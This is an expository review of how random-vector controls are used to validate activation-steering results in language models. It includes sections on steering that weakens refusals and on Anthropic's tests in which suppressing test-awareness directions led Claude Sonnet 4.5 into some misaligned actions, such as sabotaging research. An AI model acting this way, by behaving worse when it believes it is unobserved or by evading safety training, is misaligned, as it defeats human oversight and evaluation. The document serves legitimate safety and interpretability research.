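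Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training helps SAEs find the right features by using artificial activations whose features were known. They generated the activations in 100 dimensions by combining 3,200 features, about 20 at a time. When all features were equally common, one standard type of SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7% to 9%. On real activations, frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained version. The researchers suspect that TopK's advantage depends on the simplicity of the artificial data, but the standard measures may also be too lenient to detect an advantage on real activations.

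## What random directions do when used for steering

A random direction loses most of its effect when researchers don't train anything else with it, such as the steering strength. In the experiments on learned steering strengths, random directions at a fixed strength left Qwen2.5-7B's average score almost unchanged. But in other studies, a fixed random vector changed behaviour noticeably. The results seem to depend largely on how strongly the researchers steered and how they scored the text.

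### Steering in a random plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, tested random directions with a method that rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. They wanted to control whether six chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refused harmful requests. They calculated a refusal direction as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A second direction captured how this difference varies between layers. Together, the two directions define a plane, and the method turns the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle θ:

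h′ = h − p + |p| (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

Here p is the projection of the activation h onto the plane, b₁ is the refusal direction, and b₂ is the direction in the plane that is perpendicular to b₁. The part of h outside the plane stays the same, and so does the length of h.

Vu and Nguyen tried angles around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees on 104 harmful prompts. The models went from refusing to complying and back, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. When they instead used a plane spanned by two random directions, five of the six models showed little or no effect. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, behaved erratically from one angle to the next and often gave incoherent or irrelevant answers.

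They also steered in a plane formed by the refusal direction and one random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to control. Llama-3.2-3B also responded clearly, although it refused at different angles than before. Some control should survive because the plane still contains the refusal direction. All of p points along that direction at 0 degrees and opposite to it at 180 degrees.

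The failure of fully random planes is weaker evidence than it appears, because rotating an activation within such a plane barely changes it. Rotation can move an activation by at most twice the length of its projection onto the plane. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so by the k/d rule a random plane holds on average 2/3,584 of an activation's squared length. The largest possible change is therefore typically less than 5% of the activation's length. If the activation's component along the refusal direction were 20% of its length, a plane containing that direction would allow a change of at least 40%. The random planes show that the choice of plane matters for this method, but not that a random change as large as the real one would leave refusals unaffected.

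### A random direction with an effect of its own

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* compared the effect of adding a steering vector with that of adding a random vector of the same length. The researchers asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct to write long stories. A second language model listed the main events in each story and marked the "social" ones, which change the relationships between characters. The steering vector v came from a probe trained to predict whether the next event would be social.

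The researchers added v, subtracted it, added one random direction perpendicular to it, or did not steer. They generated 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths, 2,400 in total. The score was the average share of a story's events that were social, which was about 40% without steering. The table gives differences in percentage points. For the four lower strengths, the random direction's effect can be calculated from the other published differences.

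| Strength | Random vs no steering | v added vs no steering | v subtracted vs no steering | v added vs random | v subtracted vs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | +2.36 | +1.13 | +0.81 | −0.43 |
| 2 | −1.9 | +1.58 | −2.36 | +3.53 | −0.42 |
| 4 | −2.8 | +5.85 | −5.62 | +8.60 | −2.86 |
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.60 | −13.69 | +6.65 | −10.64 |
| 16 | −6.58 | +17.13 | −24.36 | +23.70 | −17.78 |
| 32 | −7.81 | +26.07 | −32.70 | +33.88 | −24.88 |

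At the two highest strengths, the random direction clearly lowered the share of social events. A random push of the same length produced about a quarter of the 32.70-point drop from subtracting v, so that drop is not all due to what the probe learned. But disturbance alone can't explain the results either, because adding v raised the share and subtracting v lowered it, each changing it by far more than the random direction did.

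Interpreting the result requires comparing v with both the random direction and no steering. Compared with no steering, v raised the share of social events by 26.07 points and the random direction lowered it by 7.81. The gap of 33.88 points between v and the random direction therefore overstates how much v raised the share. Comparing v only with no steering would not show that an arbitrary push can lower the share.

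Testing both signs of v also helps separate the effect of v's direction from general disturbance. At the highest strength, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign is (26.07 + 32.70)/2 = 29.4 points, and the part that stays the same is (26.07 − 32.70)/2 = −3.3 points. The researchers did not subtract the random direction, so they could not separate these parts for the control. If subtracting it had raised the share by about 8 points, the random direction probably happened to align slightly with something that affects social events, but if subtracting it had also lowered the share, general disturbance would be a better explanation.

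The study used only one random direction, so the ranking formula can't give a p-value below 1/2. The published p-values below 0.001 reflect variation between stories. They show that v differs from this particular random direction, not that it would outperform most others. The researchers call the control limited.

The steering vector also wasn't specific to social events. Adding it at the highest strength lowered the share of events that change a character's inner state by 16.09 points and the share that change the physical world by 24.46 points. An event can belong to several categories, so social events could have increased without these drops.

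### Random directions and refusal

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reported that steering along random directions can weaken a model's safety training. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests when steered along a named direction, this alone is therefore weak evidence that the direction controls refusal. The drop in refusals should be larger than the drops from random directions of the same length. It also helps to steer the opposite way and check whether the model starts refusing harmless requests, because a disturbance can easily stop a learned refusal but is less likely to cause a new one.

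A vector that outperforms random directions at changing one behavior may have been built to change another. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for traits such as openness change how often attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeed. In all but the smallest of their six models, the size and sign of this change closely followed the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

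Random vectors barely overlap with the refusal direction. In 3,584 dimensions, their cosine with it is typically about 0.017, so any substantial damage they do to safety training probably happens in another way. Overlap doesn't fully explain the effects of trained vectors either. Li and colleagues reduced the harm by removing each vector's component along the refusal direction, but *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that this does not fully restore safety.

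### Why some behaviours change under almost any push

The effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the residual stream. Vu and Nguyen found that activations grow roughly exponentially with depth in all six of their models, so a vector of fixed length disturbs early layers much more than late ones. Adding a random vector as long as the stream shrinks the existing signals to about 71% of their former size after normalisation. If the stream is ten times as long as the vector, the signals keep 99.5% of their size. A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the length of the activations.

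Some behaviours depend on a narrow learned response that is easy to disrupt. Vu and Nguyen cite evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Consistent with this, they found that the unsteered models gave harmful answers lower perplexity than refusals, where lower perplexity means a model assigns a text higher probability. Once an answer has started without a refusal, the model may therefore readily continue with harmful text.

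For example, suppose the first word of a refusal has a logit 3 higher than the first word of a compliant answer. If these are the only two options, the model refuses 95% of the time. Steering that halves this lead reduces the refusal rate to 82%, even if the steering direction is unrelated to refusal. A behaviour that requires several unlikely tokens in a row is much less likely to appear by accident.

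Scoring can also make broken text look like a change in behaviour. One of Vu and Nguyen's measures counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish counts as a failure to refuse. When they rotated every activation, the two smallest models often produced incoherent text. Some of these models' refusals were also in other languages, which a list of English phrases would miss. Vu and Nguyen also used two classifiers that detect harmful content and a language model that sorted answers into four types, none of which was for incoherent text.

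*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* provides a clearer example from a pilot that used Gemma-4-31B-it, with 30 stories per condition. The researchers gave stories with no identifiable events a score of zero.

| Strength | Score change, v added | Score change, v subtracted | Incoherent stories, v added | Incoherent stories, v subtracted | Incoherent stories, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.47 | +1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
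| 8 | −11.68 | −13.88 | 22 | 29 | 0 |
| 16 | −23.67 | −23.67 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 32 | −26.46 | −26.46 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

At the two highest strengths, every story steered with v was incoherent and had no events, so the score fell to zero whether the researchers added or subtracted v. If they had only subtracted v and compared the scores with those for the random direction, they would have found a large drop in social events that depended on the direction, and the random control would not have exposed the problem. They avoided this mistake by testing both signs and flagging incoherent stories.

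It is not clear why v did so much more damage than a random vector of the same length. One possible reason is that computing v involves dividing each of the probe's coefficients by how much the corresponding coordinate normally varies. This gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary, so a long push along v could take those coordinates far outside their usual range.

### Random vectors in a company's safety tests

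Anthropic used random vectors as controls when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes 100 invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model behaved well in all of them, but in more than 80% it said the scenario seemed to be a test. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave worse if it didn't recognise the tests.

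They therefore suppressed directions related to tests, fiction and suspicious content. Some of these came from a sparse autoencoder and others from pairs of contrasting prompts. As a control, they used ten randomly chosen latents from the autoencoder and scaled their vectors to the same length as those of the targeted latents.

| Condition | Mentions of a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
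| No steering | More than 80% | 0% |
| Targeted directions suppressed | Significantly fewer | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Ten random latents | Somewhat fewer | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without steering | Shown only in a chart | About 11% |

The random vectors made the model mention tests less often, which suggests that simply disturbing the model caused part of the reduction seen with the targeted directions. But they never caused a misaligned action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the misbehaviour wasn't just a result of steering the model strongly.

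This is reasonable evidence, but ten random latents are a small sample. Even a targeted vector that outperformed all ten would have a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. The 8–9% figure also comes from the most effective of several targeted vectors. The researchers didn't scale the vectors from contrasting prompts to a common length, so the random latents don't control for the length of those vectors.

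The effect also varied between tests. Suppressing the targeted directions raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. In a third test, where an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, the strongest targeted vectors caused much more concerning behaviour than random latents did.

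Comparison with random latents can't rule out every other explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that a targeted vector might combine a representation of being tested with one of ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it could directly make the model behave worse. It considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the chosen latents seems to concern good or bad behaviour. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that vectors from unrelated sentences about where a book was placed changed another model's blackmail rate about as much as targeted ones did.

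### Testing a range of strengths

Testing at only one strength can mislead researchers about both the steering vector and its control. In the OLMo experiment, neither adding nor subtracting v had a clear effect at strength 2. At strength 8, only subtracting v clearly differed from no steering, and at strength 16 both worked. Researchers should therefore add and subtract the vector and several random directions at the same range of strengths, from one too weak to have an effect to one that starts to degrade the text.

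Anthropic's researchers tuned the strengths by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the model. They say more systematic methods are needed. If a researcher reports a vector only at the strength where it works best, they should also report each random direction at its own best strength.

Researchers should count incoherent outputs separately and report the number for each condition. Anthropic excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled, which prevents nonsense from counting as misbehaviour but can distort the rates. Suppose 8 of 100 steered runs contain a misaligned action and another 20 are garbled. Excluding the garbled runs gives a rate of 10%. If those runs had been readable, the rate over all 100 runs could have been between 8% and 28%.

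The OLMo study instead kept incoherent stories and scored those without events as zero. At the highest strength, adding v produced seven stories with no events, and these zeros made v look less effective. With v added, the share of social events was 67.10% across all 100 random seeds and 72.25% across the 92 seeds for which all four conditions produced events. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on how incoherent stories are handled.

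Perplexity alone is a poor measure of coherence. In Vu and Nguyen's experiments, it fell below the unsteered level as the models became more willing to give harmful answers, so a change in perplexity can reflect what the text is about. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity. A better check would combine perplexity with a measure of repetition and a judge that doesn't know which condition produced each text, as in the OLMo study.

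A steered model can write coherent text and still do worse at other tasks, so researchers should also test it on unrelated tasks. Vu and Nguyen ran six small benchmarks at every angle. Most models kept their accuracy, but Qwen2.5-3B did worse on all six between 160 and 280 degrees. Running the same benchmarks with random vectors would show whether such a loss comes from the chosen direction or from any change of that size.

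## Choosing the random directions a steering vector must beat

Isotropic directions are easy to beat because they have almost nothing in common with a steering vector. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. A steering vector is an average of differences between activations, so it tends to lie along the few directions with the most variation, while an isotropic direction is spread evenly over all directions. Researchers have therefore designed random directions that share more of the steering vector's properties.

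### Four families of control

| Family | How to draw one | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Pick a direction with no preference for any part of the space | Length only |
| Covariance-matched | Combine the model's own activations with random weights | How much activations vary in each direction |
| Principal components | Combine the few directions of greatest variation with random weights | The part of the space where activations vary most |
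| Sign-randomised | Rebuild the steering vector from the same prompt pairs, swapping the two prompts in about half of them | The prompts, the activations and the recipe |

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An isotropic direction is as likely to point along the second coordinate as along the first, but a covariance-matched one points mostly along the first. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) draws covariance-matched directions by subtracting the mean from each activation, multiplying each difference by a random number from a normal distribution, and summing the products.

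If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, a sign-randomised direction is

v* = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

where each ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The random signs are meant to cancel whatever the pairs have in common, including the concept, while leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged.

### Pushing GPT-2 in different directions

In 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel gradually moved activations in GPT-2 small towards either another real activation or a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The model reacted sooner on the way to the real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 1,000 moves of each kind. The final layer changed fastest after an average of 41.11 steps towards real activations, compared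 with 52.49 towards random points.

Moving an activation x towards another activation y is a poor baseline for a steering vector, because it adds a multiple of y − x and so removes part of x, whereas adding a steering vector normally doesn't. Halfway to y, the activation is ½x + ½y, so half of the original signal is gone. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore proposed "mixtures", which are differences y − z between two other activations, where y and z are either both real activations or both covariance-matched random points.

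Lee and Heimersheim tested these directions in layer 6 on about 2 million tokens. Directions that subtracted x changed the model's predictions more than mixtures of the same length did. Covariance-matched mixtures had a larger effect than isotropic directions, so matching the covariance makes the baseline harder to beat. Mixtures of real activations had about the same effect as covariance-matched ones, which led them to suspect that subtracting x had influenced the earlier result. But subtraction can't fully explain that result, because both kinds of move in the earlier experiment subtracted x. Another possible reason is that a move towards a real activation ends at a natural one, while adding a mixture generally doesn't.

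The new baseline changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic direction, which looked like a defect in SAEs. Most of the gap disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim used mixtures instead, though the result varied between layers. SAE latent directions also had larger effects than isotropic directions, but only some had larger effects than covariance-matched mixtures.

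### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their controls by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measured this with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is a token's normal probability, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each direction, the researchers searched for the strength c at which the KL divergence, averaged over neutral prompts and 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the behaviour score in this search.

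For small pushes along a direction v of length 1, the divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that this approximation equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose there are two equally likely tokens, and steering raises one logit by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4. The variance is 0.16, so the approximation gives 0.08, close to the exact value of 0.078. If steering instead raises both logits by 0.4, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

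Solving for c and putting it into the linear estimate of a push's effect gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

where g is the gradient of the behaviour score. With κ fixed, the effect depends on how much a direction moves the score relative to how much it disturbs the predictions in general. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 1 for another. At equal length, the first causes four times the KL divergence of the second, so the second must be twice as long to match it. A control that the model hardly responds to therefore gets a bigger push, which gives it a better chance of changing the behaviour. In a synthetic model, *FishBack* (2026) compared steering directions chosen using F with directions chosen using ordinary length. For the same change in a concept, using F caused less KL divergence, and its advantage grew as the model's sensitivity became more uneven.

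Comparing directions of equal length can also mislead researchers when they erase a direction instead of adding it. Erasing removes the activation's component along that direction, and the size of that component varies between directions. Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?* that erasing covariance-matched directions in Llama-3.2-3B changed activations about 1.9 times as much as erasing the direction under test.

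A match by KL divergence holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens, and the formulas become unreliable for large pushes. Some controls can't be matched at all. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) came within 10% of the target for 94.7% of controls across four models, but for only 82% in Mistral 7B.

### One steering vector against 960 controls

Luo and colleagues used this method to audit a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less ready to agree with a user who is wrong). Adding the vector in layer 28 raised the logit difference between two possible answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 test items. They then tested 320 directions from each of three families, one of which used the top eight principal components.

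| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws with at least the vector's effect | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosines with the vector | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the vector beat the first two families and narrowly failed against the sign-randomised one. Four draws out of 320 give a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156, which the Holm correction leaves unchanged because it is the largest of the three p-values. The vector would have passed with two such draws instead of four.

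The principal-component controls are strong because the steering vector lies mostly in the same eight dimensions as they do. If it lay entirely in those dimensions, its cosines with the controls would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value is 0.338, so about nine-tenths of the vector's squared length lies in those dimensions.

The researchers then compared each control's effect with its cosine similarity to the steering vector. The table pools the three families and shows some of their groups.

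| Average cosine | Number of directions | Average effect | Share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

The effect rises quickly with cosine at first and then levels off. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 shares only 9% of its squared length with the steering vector, yet directions with cosines near 0.3 had 73% of its effect. The experiment shows that the vector works better than directions perpendicular to it, but not that it works better than the many directions that point roughly the same way. Luo and colleagues did not assign the cosines experimentally, and the families differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that alignment alone caused the larger effects. It also covers only one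 behaviour in one layer of one model.

Reversing the steering vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90, so the part that doesn't depend on the vector's sign is only (4.23 − 3.90)/2 ≈ 0.17. The isotropic random directions had an average effect of 1.12, so they evidently disturb this model in a way that the steering vector doesn't. Their average is therefore not a component of the steering vector's effect, and subtracting it from 4.23 would not remove the share due to general disturbance.

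In another check, the researchers built directions by mixing the gradient of the behaviour score with random noise. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient had an average effect of 4.27, slightly more than the steering vector, whose cosine to the gradient was 0.154. A direction that is almost entirely noise can therefore match a good steering vector if it contains a little of the gradient.

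### Why random signs leave so much alignment

The sign-randomised controls are hard to beat because many of them resemble the steering vector. Their cosines with it have a standard deviation of 0.577, the value expected for random directions in three dimensions, although the space has 5,120 dimensions. The four controls with effects at least as large as the vector's had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93.

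Luo and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let u be the direction of the steering vector, with length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be how far the difference for pair i extends along it. The control's component along u is the average of the εᵢpᵢ. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is rms(p)/√n, where rms stands for the root mean square. The control's total length is about rms(|d|)/√n, because differences with random signs add up like the steps of a random walk. The cosine is the ratio of the component to the length, so √n cancels:

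standard deviation of the cosines ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(|dᵢ|)

For example, suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has a component of 6 along u and 8 in a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair. The steering vector then has a component of 6 along u and about 0.8 in other directions. A control made with random signs typically has a component of only 0.6 along u, but still about 0.8 in other directions. Its length is therefore about 1, and its cosine with u is typically 0.6. The random signs reduce the component along u by 90%, but rescaling the control to the steering vector's length multiplies it by about six, which raises that component to 3.6.

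Using more pairs wouldn't reduce the control's overlap with the steering vector, since it shrinks both parts of the control equally. Using pairs that agree better increases the overlap, because agreement raises A. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that agreement also makes the steering vector longer relative to the individual pairs' differences.

For the audited vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of prompts, model and layer, the standard deviation of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with an average error of 0.075. All 21 came from two related series of Qwen models, so the overlap may be smaller in other models.

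### Validity and the power to discriminate

The p-value of 0.0156 is valid despite the overlap if, under the null hypothesis, swapping the two prompts in any pair would leave the probability of the data unchanged. This property is called exchangeability. The real vector then comes from one of many equally likely sign patterns, however closely some of the other patterns' vectors resemble it.

The overlap limits what the test can detect. A quarter of the controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector, so the vector had to outperform directions partly aligned with it. Failing to outperform them at the 0.01 level is weak evidence that the vector's effect isn't specific. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

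Exchangeability is also doubtful here because every positive answer in the prompt pairs began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". A vector that only made the model say "No" could therefore beat the sign-randomised controls even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy.

### A stricter test and its positive controls

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do well on the items where it worked least well. They took the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, and compared it with the same figure for each control. The vector's figure was −1.50, so it pushed the model towards the wrong answer by 1.5 or more on at least seven items. It failed against all three families of controls, with corrected p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. They hadn't measured how often this tail test would detect a real effect, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity,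 not as evidence against it.

To check that a vector could pass the test, they ran the full procedure on two other vectors. One made the model continue English text in French, and the other made its text less toxic. They used 512 items and 999 draws per family.

| Model | French continuation | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Pass | Pass |

The sign-randomised controls in this study may have been easier to beat than those in the audit of the sycophancy vector. Every block of 16 pairs had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs, which cancels whatever all the pairs share equally. With signs balanced this way, the component along u in the example with 100 pairs would be close to zero instead of 0.6. Any remaining alignment could come only from variation between the pairs.

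The three passes against sign-randomised controls are also fragile. They hold if both orientations of each pair are equally likely, but none holds in a conservative analysis with Γ = 1.10, which in the usual notation allows odds of up to 1.1 to 1, or about 52% to 48%. A slight imbalance in how the researchers wrote their prompts might therefore be enough to explain the passes.

The sycophancy vector also worked less well on new data. The researchers built vectors from factual claims for three models and tested them on 1,024 new items. The vectors reliably moved the logit difference in the intended direction only in Qwen3-14B, and they did not reliably increase the share of correct answers in any model.

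### Harder controls in other experiments

Raj also found sign-randomised controls the hardest to beat. The study covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at 109 combinations of layer and strength chosen in advance. For each combination, Raj drew 20 controls from each family and checked whether the steering vector's effect exceeded their 97.5th percentile.

| Control | Settings where the vector exceeded it | Lowest share in any model |
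|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 96% | 91% |
| Isotropic, equal KL divergence | 84% | 80% |
| Sign-randomised, equal length | 72% | 53% |

With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest effect drawn, so the result for any one setting is uncertain. The order of the families still fits the geometry. Matching by KL divergence made isotropic controls harder to beat, and sign randomisation made the test harder still.

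Raj's controls had almost no effect on average, unlike the isotropic directions in the SteerCheck audit. This average doesn't rule out a general effect of disturbance, because Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour and counted movement in the intended direction as positive. If any disturbance raised a score, the rise would count as a gain when steering towards the behaviour and a loss when steering away, and the two would mostly cancel.

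In one experiment by Eftekharizadeh, a covariance-matched control would have given the wrong impression. Models read that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, answered a multiple-choice question, and then explained their answer. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that represented which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions predicted this with an R² of 0.95. Erasing them moved the model's predictions only 0.28% of the way towards what they would have been if the expert had named a different option. This tiny effect was still larger than that of erasing covariance-matched directions in all three repetitions.

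Eftekharizadeh then ran the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels. The resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size, so most of the effect didn't require a direction fitted to the true labels.

However, some of it could still come from the expert's choice if the scrambled directions overlapped with the real one, as the sign-randomised vectors did in Qwen3-14B. Overlap matters even more when researchers erase a direction. Erasing v is the same operation as erasing −v, so controls with negative cosines also reproduce the effect instead of cancelling it. The cosines between the real and scrambled directions would show how much this matters.

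### When a vector follows the letter instead of the meaning

A steering vector can beat random directions without having the effect it is named for. Gao and colleagues showed this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The researchers built steering vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

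Suppose a vector is meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", and the new key is A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The vector should now favour A if it represents the concept, but still favour C if it represents the letter. The table gives averages over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of isotropic directions of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
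|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original key, both explanations predict the same result, so the 4.63 is consistent with either. With every other key, the effect mostly followed the letters. In two cases, the vectors on average moved the model away from the intended meaning.

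The researchers next replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and displayed the options in every possible order. The effect depended more on an option's place in its sequence of letters or numbers than on its row on the page. For instance, a vector that had favoured C now tended to favour Z or 3, wherever that option appeared. The effect was much weaker with the new symbols, falling in Mistral 7B from about 4.7 with A, B and C to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers. Across all these conditions, the effect depended more on sequence than on meaning in three of the four models, but more on meaning in Qwen2.5-7B.

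### The small part of the vector that does the work

To find the source of the effect, Gao and colleagues calculated the gradients of the logit differences between the letters. These gradients lie mostly in a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. The part of the steering vector inside this subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the vector's effect on the letters. The rest of the vector kept only 1.0%. By the k/d rule, a random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in a subspace this small.

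The researchers also drew covariance-matched directions inside the subspace and scaled them to the length of the vector's part in that subspace. These directions changed the answer probabilities almost as much overall as the vector did, but their average effect on the original letters was 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the vector. Their average is small partly because opposite effects cancel, so the individual effects would be more informative. Still, the vector did much better than directions of the same length in the same subspace that caused a similar total disturbance. Even a control this closely matched could not reveal that the vector was moving letters rather than meanings.

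The effect also depended on where the researchers computed the vector. Their main vectors came from the last token before the answer, after the model had read the list of options. Vectors from the end of the scenario, before that list, had 98% less effect on the letters, but they didn't follow the meaning strongly either.

On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, models judge actions as bad, ok or good. The average effect there followed the meaning more than the letters with all five alternative keys. Gao and colleagues used different prompts and strengths for this dataset, and in three of the four models they steered in an earlier layer, near the middle. On NormBank, the effect also followed the meaning slightly more when they steered halfway through the models, but it followed the letters more when they steered three-quarters of the way through, so the choice of layer could partly explain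 the difference between the datasets. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the effect followed the letters more on average, but in Qwen2.5-7B it again followed the meaning.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found a similar problem with vectors for simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the correct vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four other directions of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. But when the output labels were remapped, part of the steering effect stayed with the old labels, even though the unsteered models used the new ones.

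### Testing the name directly

Changing the answer key works because it makes two explanations of an effect predict different results. Luo and colleagues did something similar for sycophancy by writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result researchers would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. Those three vectors seem to make the model contradict the user whether or not the user is right.

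*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers who claim a vector improves reasoning also apply it to problems the model already solves. If accuracy collapses there, the vector is probably just pushing the model towards a particular label. The paper also recommends reporting the vector's cosine similarity with the output directions for the labels.

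Multiple-choice results may also fail to predict what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted the choice between two lettered answers but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, yet it made free text more sycophantic. In Raj's experiments, both adding and subtracting the hallucination vectors raised the hallucination rating of free text from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

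Researchers can also use the different answer keys to build a better vector. Gao and colleagues computed a vector under each of the six possible keys and averaged them, so that the letters largely cancelled out. Averaging reduced the effect from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original key, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected". Llama and Gemma now followed the meaning more than the letters, while Mistral still followed the letters slightly more.
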